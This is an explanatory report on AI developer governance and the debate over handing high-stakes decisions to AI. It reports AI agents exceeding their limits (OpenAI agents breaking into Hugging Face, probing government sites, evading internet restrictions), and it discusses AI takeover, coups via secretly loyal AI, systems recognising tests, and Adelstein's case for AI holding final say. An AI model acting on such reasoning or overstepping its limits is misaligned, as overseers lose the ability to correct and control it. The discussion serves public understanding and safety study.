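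Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted a court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to reject the case because Musk had waited too long to bring it. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reports that a separate antitrust question remained open. So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Musk was the person best able to test that promise in court, but he also owned a competing company, which made it easy for OpenAI to describe the lawsuit as sabotage.

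### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave some power over its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and that they choose new trustees in consultation with it. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

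Anthropic's founders also kept a great deal of power. The company's shares began trading in November 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of some directors. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to use it, so four people can outvote all other shareholders on those matters. In an early copy of its filing, which Reuters saw, the company called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company, which the founders run, was thus claiming that they are both competent and well motivated.

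NPR reports that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of press reports, suggests that the Trust picks only three directors by itself and can't appoint or remove the seventh without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If this is right, the Trust can't assemble a new majority against the founders' wishes.

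The founders and other shareholders can also abolish the Trust. This takes the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders. A single co-founder can therefore save it, which is a real protection as long as at least one of them disagrees with the rest. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful new model, founders and employees could join forces and neutralise the trustees. They would have a lot of money at stake, since each co-founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion. (The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the motive, but people can want a company to win for reasons other than money.)

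Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and that the Trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. Outsiders also find it hard to check how the Trust works because the agreement that governs it isn't public, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* shortly before the IPO.

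| | Who chooses the company's directors | Who can remove the people who choose them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in November 2023 | The nonprofit's directors, who also chose one another | Formally nobody outside the board; in practice, the staff forced most of them out |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose one another | Nobody outside the Foundation, unless a state attorney general goes to court |
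| Anthropic since November 2026 | The Trust for up to four seats, and in effect the founders for the rest | Trustees choose one another; all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes can abolish the Trust |

The public appears in the table only through an attorney general. Both companies have tried to guard against bad leaders by adding another small group that selects its own members. This helps if the second group is independent and better motivated than the first, but outsiders must also take this partly on trust.

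### What developers promised and what they did

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do useful safety research. It said it would instead publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

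This reasoning may be correct, but it comes from the argument for building AI first, which Anthropic already accepted when it made the promise. The company could have seen in 2023 that it would lose the most by pausing in a close race, which is also when the public would most need a pause. In its favour, it announced the change openly.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made another promise, that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so it is probably a better guide than Amodei's promise to what the company will do.

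Anthropic has also acted to its own disadvantage. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Earlier that year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk to national security". These actions are better evidence of good motives than any speech. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it believed it was ahead, so the episode is little guide to what it would do if it were behind. Conduct that earns a reputation for safety is also weaker evidence when that reputation could help a company gain enormous power, because an untrustworthy company then has more reason to imitate a trustworthy one.

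OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Whatever its motives, OpenAI couldn't have warned anyone before it knew what its agents had done. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release.

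OpenAI could have made its next disclosure sooner. The Associated Press reported that the company's agents had probed American government websites during the summer, and that it revealed this in late September, hours before pausing the training of its latest models. OpenAI linked the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Holding back a finished product is expensive, and it counts in OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to tell the public, so outsiders could not know if it had found a similar problem in another model and released it anyway.

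In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Within about five weeks, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers received work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block what METR publishes. It can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how the models are built, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

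OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't give the assessors employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

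In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will tell them less. CNBC also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay the evaluators.

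The weaker commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for acting on the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

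At least the accord now has some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has also begun investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the agency to compel executives to testify, which the companies' promises could not do.

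### Taking power with AI systems

Besides breaking a promise about safety, a developer could misuse its position by using its AI systems to take control of a country. Coups have usually required many helpers, since soldiers have to obey the new leaders and officials have to keep the government running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could do the helpers' work, so that a few people, or even one, could seize power without persuading anybody else.

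A head of state might use AI to seize power openly, by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of a company would more likely have to do it secretly, perhaps by training a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that the army and government later used. If AI systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on to later generations without any human engineer putting it there. A company well ahead of its rivals could also keep its best system to itself and use it to plan strategy, hack computers and design weapons.

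No one has carried out such a coup, and these are scenarios rather than forecasts. But the OpenAI board crisis shows how much power staff currently have. Altman's employees could defy the board because the company was worth little without them, and they could have defied him for the same reason. They would lose this power if AI systems could do their jobs. NPR reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and researchers estimated that most of the acceleration came from AI tools helping the company's own researchers.

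In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho applies the same idea to whole societies. Rulers have always needed other people to work and fight for them, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines could do both, a small elite would have less reason to put up with elections or pay for public schools. AI companies might also punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to their systems. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He argues that keeping AI under human control doesn't solve the problem unless somebody also controls the people in charge of it.

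### Whether anyone asked the public

Amodei agrees that companies shouldn't settle these matters alone. In late November 2026, Axios reported that other AI executives were objecting to the view, which they said was common inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to AI systems. Amodei denied wanting to surrender human free will and said he had consistently argued that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI.

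The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in his newsletter, Obsolete, that a democratic process would have started with whether to build the technology at all. Amodei and his rivals have already made that choice, he argued, and the public can now only suggest adjustments. He cited an exercise in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its AI should follow. The company decided whether to ask and what to do with the answers. Lovely compared Amodei to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons first and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

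Lovely also suspects that no public would vote to build machines designed to replace its own labour. He may be right, but he offers no evidence. His main point doesn't depend on it, because people can object to not being asked even if they would have said yes.

A developer could reply that elected governments have known about this work for years and could have banned it. In the United States, an elected president has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and chosen not to regulate them more strictly. So the developers didn't decide entirely alone. But governments often fail to act because they are slow or don't understand what is happening, and the argument for building AI first is supposed to rest on developers understanding it better than governments do. It would be odd for a company to claim the right to decide because legislators know too little, and then treat their inaction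 as permission.

When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said that a single government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could", and that some kind of joint oversight by several democracies might be better. The coup scenarios support his point about governments, since a president with a loyal AI army would be at least as dangerous as a chief executive with a secretly loyal one. So does the dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to help with mass surveillance.

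This is a good reason not to hand everything to one government, but it doesn't justify leaving it with one company. Even if the two are equally likely to abuse the technology, voters can remove a government, at least until it uses AI to make itself irremovable. Amodei's preferred solution may also come too late. He told CBS that joint governance would be "the work of years", and he has written that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the companies will have made the most important decisions before the democracies agree on how to share them.

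## The case for and against handing high-stakes decisions to AI

Joint oversight by several democracies, which Amodei prefers, would still leave people in charge. In a handover, AI systems would have the final say on high-stakes decisions. Some people think a handover would be a catastrophe, and others think it would be the best future available.

### Tasks, advice and the final say

An AI system performs a task when people set the goal and can reject the result, as when it drives a passenger to an address. It advises when it makes a recommendation and a person decides. People hand over a decision only when they give the system the final say, so that its choice takes effect even if the people nominally responsible disagree.

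Advice can become the final decision without anyone intending it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limitations. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reads the ruling as letting the program inform a sentence but not determine it. This limit works as long as judges can form their own opinion of the defendant. A judge too busy to do so, who followed the score every time, would have handed the decision to the program without any change in the law.

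An AI that is given a task can also end up making decisions. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Engineers are supervising a task as long as they understand that code and can reject it. If they began approving changes they couldn't follow, Claude would in practice be deciding how to build its successor.

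### Adelstein's argument

Forethought published Matthew Adelstein's case for a handover in June 2026 as a personal guest post, so the views are his own. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could decide much faster.
2. People who stay in charge will probably make grave moral errors, even with excellent AI advisers.
3. A handover needn't take away people's say over what they care about most, and the benefits outweigh whatever say they do lose.
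4. Therefore, once there is good evidence that AI systems are ready, people should give them the final say on most high-stakes decisions.

The second premise explains why Adelstein isn't satisfied with AI advisers. He thinks people often don't act on moral conclusions they accept. For example, those who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He expects that most people wouldn't care if an AI told them that wild animal suffering was an enormous problem. He also points out that people make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors that remain will be the ones they most resist correcting.

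He sorts possible futures into three kinds. In the first, and best, the world follows the correct moral values, if there are any. In the second, it follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, which he expects if people keep control, nobody steers the world by any particular values. He guesses that the second kind has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second's.

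The gaps are so large because plausible moral theories recommend very different futures. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, so it could favour a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. A critical-level theory counts an extra life as an improvement only if it is good enough, so it might rank the same future below an empty one. Adelstein imagines the compromise as a parliament of theories, in which totalism would get half the seats if half of all people would become totalists after careful reflection.

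### Virtue, intelligence and speed

Adelstein thinks AI systems could have any degree of virtue because people design them with moral aims, whereas humans evolved through a process that had none. He already finds AI systems nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to most presidents', but he doesn't think Claude is coherent enough yet to be president.

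The freedom to design an AI system suggests that a very virtuous one is possible, but it would also let a developer build one loyal only to him. Pleasant conversation is weak evidence of how a system would use power, since a badly motivated system could easily imitate it. For example, OpenAI's chatbots were politely answering questions in the same summer that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Adelstein accepts that nobody should hand power to a system that may have hidden aims, so his claim about virtue is mostly a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

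Greater intelligence would clearly help with factual questions, such as whether a virus will spread, but it is harder to know how much it would help with moral ones. Adelstein admits that people cannot check answers in ethics the way they can in many other fields, though he thinks the problem is far from hopeless. On a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could improve their own philosophy as much as the plan requires by repeatedly evaluating it.

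Adelstein argues that if an AI system judges better than people do, it will usually be right when the two disagree, so a human veto would make its decisions worse. He compares the veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But unlike high-stakes decisions, chess has an agreed standard for winning, so Carlsen's record proves his skill, and a lost game does little harm.

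A veto can be worth having even if the people who hold it are usually wrong when they use it. Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions, of which 95 are good and 5 would be disastrous. Its human overseers wrongly block 19 of the good ones and correctly block 3 of the disasters. They are wrong in 19 of the 22 cases where they step in, but the veto is still worthwhile if a disaster is more than about six times as bad as losing a good decision (19 ÷ 3 = 6.3). With a technology that could ruin a society, a disaster could easily be thousands of times as bad. The calculation assumes that blocking a decision is safe, which isn't true if the decision is how to stop an outbreak.

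The remaining argument for handing decisions to AI is speed. Some decisions, such as how to block a cyberattack, may have to be made faster than any person can think. This is a good reason to let AI systems carry out instructions that people have agreed on in advance, but a weaker reason to let them choose the goals, which people can usually discuss for months beforehand. If AI systems develop too quickly for people to govern them, one response is to slow the development down.

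### Grave moral errors

The historical part of Adelstein's case is convincing. He quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who suspects that every past society engaged in systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars or routine torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first with nothing serious to regret. Adelstein thinks the worst future error might be mistreating digital minds (conscious computer programs), which could vastly outnumber humans.

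However, AI systems learn mostly from the writing of the same fallible societies, and today's companies decide how to train them. The systems could therefore share many of our errors, including ones nobody has noticed. Adelstein wants systems that revise their values in response to argument. That might free them from inherited mistakes, but it might also lead them to abandon values that people were right to hold, and by then people might be unable to tell which had happened.

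The case also relies heavily on Adelstein's guesses about value. If the best future is worth 100, his figures imply that a future under human control is worth less than 1. Even if it were worth 1, a handover with a 2 per cent chance of the best future and a 98 per cent chance of a worthless one would be the better bet, because 0.02 × 100 = 2. Adelstein doesn't recommend any such gamble and wants strong evidence first. But if human control would produce a future worth 50, a handover would need better than even odds of the best future, and better odds still if failure could bring enormous suffering. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures.

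### Whether people would lose their say

Adelstein has several replies to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people. One is that keeping power in human hands might disenfranchise far more beings. If digital minds exist in huge numbers and cannot vote, most of the population will have no say. He suggests giving them political rights, as liberal societies have done for other excluded groups. They would then come to make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them.

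This reply depends on whether computer programs can be conscious, which nobody knows, though Adelstein argues that even a small chance matters when the numbers are so large. A more practical problem is that a company that could make a billion copies of a program overnight might control a billion votes. Even if digital minds deserve protection and some share of power, that doesn't mean whoever can make the most of them should win every election.

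He also proposes a deal in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they value. But the AI systems would be much more powerful than people, so people would keep the solar system only as long as the systems had good enough motives to honour the deal.

Lastly, Adelstein says that democracy may matter only because of its results. He notes that we don't let children vote, and we don't think the public must have a say in which cancer treatments to develop. These cases differ from a handover to AI because children grow up and get the vote, and cancer researchers work under laws that voters can change. Adelstein doesn't claim to have settled what makes democracy valuable. Even if it matters for other reasons too, he says, a handover might benefit billions of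 beings for every person who lost a say, and he thinks that would be worth it.

He also questions whether keeping people in charge is the cautious choice. He notes that people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so human control can be hard to reverse too. He would like an early handover to include a legal process for taking power back. But human rulers eventually die, and until now they have needed other people to enforce their orders. An AI government might neither die nor need people to enforce its orders, so a mistaken handover could be much harder to undo than a mistaken delay.

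### Objections that don't depend on bad AI

The philosopher Sean Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* (2025) that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail against an AI ruler as wise and kind as the one Adelstein hopes for. Some of these objections clearly lose their force. Giving graduates extra votes would place some citizens above others, but an AI system could rule all citizens equally and needn't belong to any social class.

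Estlund's worry that educated voters might share a hidden bias is weaker for an AI ruler, which wasn't educated alongside a group of peers. But the worry would still apply if thousands of copies of one system ran every ministry, because they would all have the same training, and a single undetected flaw could affect every decision.

Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies equally to AI, and so does his acceptability requirement. Adelstein wants the systems to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. A devout citizen could reject their conclusions and still have a qualified point of view. Adelstein could answer that nobody can reasonably reject a decision that saves billions of lives, and Estlund has no general rule to settle this.

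Donahue adds his own objection, that epistocracy in all its forms denies a people an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means achievements of the people as a whole. When a country abolishes slavery after decades of argument, its citizens have done something admirable together. If an AI ruler had abolished it for them, the law would be just as good, but they would not have achieved it.

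This objection applies even in Adelstein's best case, where the AI system is competent and well motivated. It is weak against a handover that would end a great evil sooner, because an enslaved person has no reason to wait while the slave-owners improve their record. It is stronger against a permanent handover of everything, because the citizens would never get to decide anything important for themselves, even after the worst evils were gone.

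The philosopher Ted Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* (2024) that we can't judge plans to automate politics until we know what makes democracy valuable. In 2018, for example, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would vote as that citizen would. Someone who values democracy because it gives everybody equal influence might prefer this to a single AI ruler, even one that made wiser laws. Someone who values arguing and deciding with fellow citizens would object to both. Someone who cares only about results would choose whichever worked better, and so has the least reason to resist handing political decisions to AI.

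### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that existing theories of government rely on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. This similarity lets the ruled follow the rulers' reasons, judge their performance and contest their decisions. For example, the gap in knowledge between a central banker and a legislator is limited. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still compare inflation with the bank's target, question its governor and eventually appoint somebody else.

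A ruler whose abilities far exceeded everyone else's could weaken all these checks at once, because each requires overseers who can judge the ruler's work independently. If three checks each miss an abuse 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If all three fail whenever the same overseers misunderstand a decision, and that happens 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 20 per cent, and adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

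On Raz's account, people can have good reason to obey an authority they don't understand if its record shows that they do better by obeying. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, but one that gets harder to follow as the gap in ability between the AI and the people it rules grows. A far more capable ruler could change society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. It could also predict which statistics people would use to judge it, and influence those statistics.

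Rost distinguishes a decision that people can't inspect from one that they couldn't understand even if they saw all the reasoning. COMPAS had only the first problem, because its method was simple but its developer kept it secret. Better tools for examining AI systems might solve that problem. Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to present the second problem as well, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

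His argument is probably too pessimistic about some decisions, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People who couldn't have invented a drug can still run a trial to see if it works. The argument applies best to decisions whose results are disputed or take decades to appear, which include many of the most important decisions in government.

Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody has an unchecked ability to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate people because they couldn't stop it.

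Rost considers the objection that an AI ruler was bound to fail a test based on democratic theory. He replies that the test gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks mostly meet its standard for accountability. This is a fair defence of the test, but it won't persuade somebody like Adelstein, who doubts that people need to control their government as long as it decides well.

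### The dispute of November 2026

An Axios report on views inside Anthropic, published on 25 November 2026, turned the argument into a public quarrel between AI companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, rival executives objected to a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it.

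The claim about how common this view is comes from unnamed sources, but Axios also cited a product vision slide from several years ago. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which republished Axios's follow-up, the slide summed up the better world the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is evidence that somebody at the company once put the idea in those words, but it doesn't establish that the company adopted the idea or that the writer was serious.

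Amodei posted his denial on X the same day, and NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes most of the post. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it decides better or faster than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination to get those benefits. He said that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He was rejecting Adelstein's third premise, since he wouldn't accept the trade even if AI governed better.

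Amodei said his views on automating particular tasks were more mixed. He thinks letting AI systems drive cars or design drugs will save many lives, but that society may want to limit automation where it eliminates too many jobs or lets AI improve itself too fast. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

*The Straits Times* points out that he didn't address some of his earlier remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he had said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to people. The first remark could fit his distinction between tasks and government if he meant tasks like driving. The second was a prediction, so he may not have wanted it to come true.

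Two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken publicly. Earlier in November, Sam Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both men would benefit if the public came to see Anthropic as the company that wanted machines in charge. Amodei accused some AI chief executives, without naming any, of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else.

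Wang's critics made a similar complaint. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who noted that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an agreement with China to do the same.

In his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz defended Amodei against Axios, confirming that the post matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. It isn't clear whether this is the slide that Axios quoted.

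Mowshowitz dislikes "handoverism", his word for planning to let AI systems take charge. But every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. Barak himself thinks this will fail on the current path. His approach would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

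This is one writer's survey of the proposals, so it can't prove that no stable alternative exists. But a company that promises human control while building systems much more capable than people needs to explain how that control would last, and the executives' statements don't. Stopping development has its own problem, since every country that could build such systems would have to stop and keep checking that the others had. Adelstein also expects people to lose control eventually if superintelligent AI exists, but he concludes that they should instead choose good AI rulers while they still can.

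### How power could pass without a decision

All these positions suggest that somebody will decide whether to hand over power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone deciding to hand it over and without any AI system plotting to take it.

Like Carvalho, they start from the point that governments treat people fairly well partly because they need them, and they extend it to economies and cultures. Competition could then wear away that need, in steps like these:

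1. A company that replaces staff with cheaper and better AI systems gains on its rivals, so they do the same.
2. Wages make up less of the economy, and governments rely more on taxing companies that run on AI.
3. Those governments have less need to please citizens, who can no longer do much harm by refusing to work or fight.
4. The companies that benefit use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

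Each step toward handing decisions to AI could be sensible for the person who takes it. A minister who refuses to use AI might run a slower and less accurate department than a colleague who accepts it. The colleague might at first overrule the system in ten cases out of a hundred, then in one, and finally stop reading the files. She would still be legally in charge, but nobody left in her department would know enough to disagree with the system.

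Rost describes how even an AI system with a limited legal mandate could gain power like this. If it did its first job well, legislatures might vote to give it others. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency, and people might approve afterwards because the result was good. Many problems also span several fields, so a system responsible for preventing pandemics could end up with a say over farming and air travel.

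Adelstein agrees that a handover might happen gradually, and says the kind he wants could look much like gradual disempowerment, except that the AI systems would have good values. But he expects some distinct decisions to remain, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system, and thinks people could use those decisions to check whether the systems were ready. Kulveit and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because by the time people voted on such a decision, the economy might depend so heavily on AI that refusing was no longer realistic.

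Aligned AI systems might not solve the problem, even if they warned their owners about what was happening. Each owner could believe the warning and still carry on, because a company that stopped alone would lose to its rivals. Well-behaved AI systems might help the owners coordinate, but they couldn't solve this coordination problem if the owners didn't want to cooperate.

### Takeover by a person or by an AI system

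Human control of AI could mean that one person uses it to rule everyone else, though people who defend human control usually have democratic control in mind. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, discusses this danger in a set of rough notes, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He thinks it plausible that a person who used AI to seize the world would rule worse than an AI system that seized it for itself.

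One of his reasons is that current AI systems seem more patient, honest and selfless than most people, so AI systems as capable as people might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. The person who seized power also wouldn't be randomly chosen, because ruthless people are more likely to try and to succeed.

Davidson acknowledges that a similar point applies to AI. If a system seized power against its makers' wishes, its training must have gone badly wrong. If 95 per cent of AI systems were good and would never seize power, and the other 5 per cent might, every AI takeover would come from that 5 per cent, and the good behaviour of the rest would not make a takeover any less bad. The comparison between human and AI takeovers therefore depends on whether a failed attempt to make an AI system good would leave it slightly flawed or completely indifferent to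 people. A human tyrant would probably want some people to survive and enjoy themselves, but he might also enjoy cruelty, which an indifferent machine would not.

Davidson's claim matters to anyone who thinks that keeping a human in charge is always safer. If the human is a would-be dictator, an AI system that refuses his orders could be the last protection everyone else has. But if a developer had made that system secretly loyal to himself, people who thought they were giving power to a wise machine would actually be giving it to the developer. Even if Davidson is right, his claim doesn't justify letting AI systems seize power, and it has little bearing on a careful handover, in which people would at least try to choose good systems.

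## Testing whether an AI system deserves the power

Adelstein's case for a handover depends on people giving power only to AI systems that have earned it. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, he lists six conditions for a system to meet before it takes over most critical decisions. For each of them there is something people could look for, and some way in which it could mislead them:

| Condition | What people could look for | What could mislead them |
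|---|---|---|
| Alignment (no hidden aims) | Good conduct where misconduct is possible and would pay, or direct evidence from inside the system | The system may recognise the test |
| Philosophical aptitude | High marks from professional philosophers and on benchmarks | Persuasive mistakes also earn high marks |
| No lock-in of values | Changes of view in response to new evidence | The system can't yet lock anything in |
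| Coherence | The same preferences whenever and however people ask | A consistently bad system would pass |
| Intelligence | Correct answers to hard questions that people can check | The skill may not carry over to other questions |
| Testing at low stakes | Good results in a smaller job, such as running a company | Small jobs bring smaller temptations |

Intelligence is the easiest of these to check, because a system can demonstrate it by repeatedly solving problems that nobody could solve before. But Adelstein would hand over most decisions only to systems with "immense cognitive superiority", and the more intelligent a system is than its examiners, the harder it is for them to check anything else about it.

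Adelstein wants the system's preferences to stay stable unless it meets a good reason to change them. Examiners could give one copy a sound argument for some conclusion and another copy an equally fluent but fallacious one, then check whether only the sound argument has an effect. This works where the examiners can tell the two arguments apart. Asking the system about its preferences is less useful. Adelstein observes that today's models already express more concern about lock-in than most people do, but those who don't yet hold power usually support limits on it.

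Openness to new values also makes evidence about alignment go out of date. If a system's values are supposed to change as it reflects, even a perfect test of its motives this year is weak evidence about its motives in twenty years.

Adelstein is confident that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead, since a misaligned superintelligence might well have killed us. This holds for a system that would attack as soon as it could, but one that did better by waiting would look the same as an aligned one while it waited. People could also collect this evidence only by building the system and living with it. Adelstein allows that people might hand over power before they are sure if the alternative is worse. Developers already say something similar about their rivals, so this exception could easily make the requirement to be sure meaningless.

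### What is easier to check in an AI system than in a person

In Plato's Republic, Glaucon asks what a man would do with a ring that made him invisible. Nobody could run that experiment, but researchers can come close to it with an AI system. They can put the system in a simulated office where it seems to control both the accounts and the cameras, and watch what it does. They can then erase its memory of the episode and start again, whereas a human candidate would remember the first trial.

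Examiners can also change one detail at a time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to give only praise to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. Catching a person doing this might take years of anecdotes, but an examiner can test a model by submitting the same draft twice, under two employers' names, and comparing the comments.

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it runs. Interpretability, the study of what those numbers represent, sometimes reveals what the model is responding to. A developer can also search the text the model learned from, while no one can search a person's upbringing in the same way. Both methods were key to uncovering one model's hidden goal, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

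### What ten thousand clean trials would show

If a system behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, examiners can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every test, and this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003.

No politician has ever had a record like that, and it would be good enough for many jobs. But a system that governed a country might make a million decisions a year, and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow up to 300 failures. That would hardly matter if they were all wrong parking fines, but a single wrong decision about who may keep a deadly virus could be a disaster. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, examiners would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

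Copies of one system also share its flaws, so they could all make the same mistake at once.

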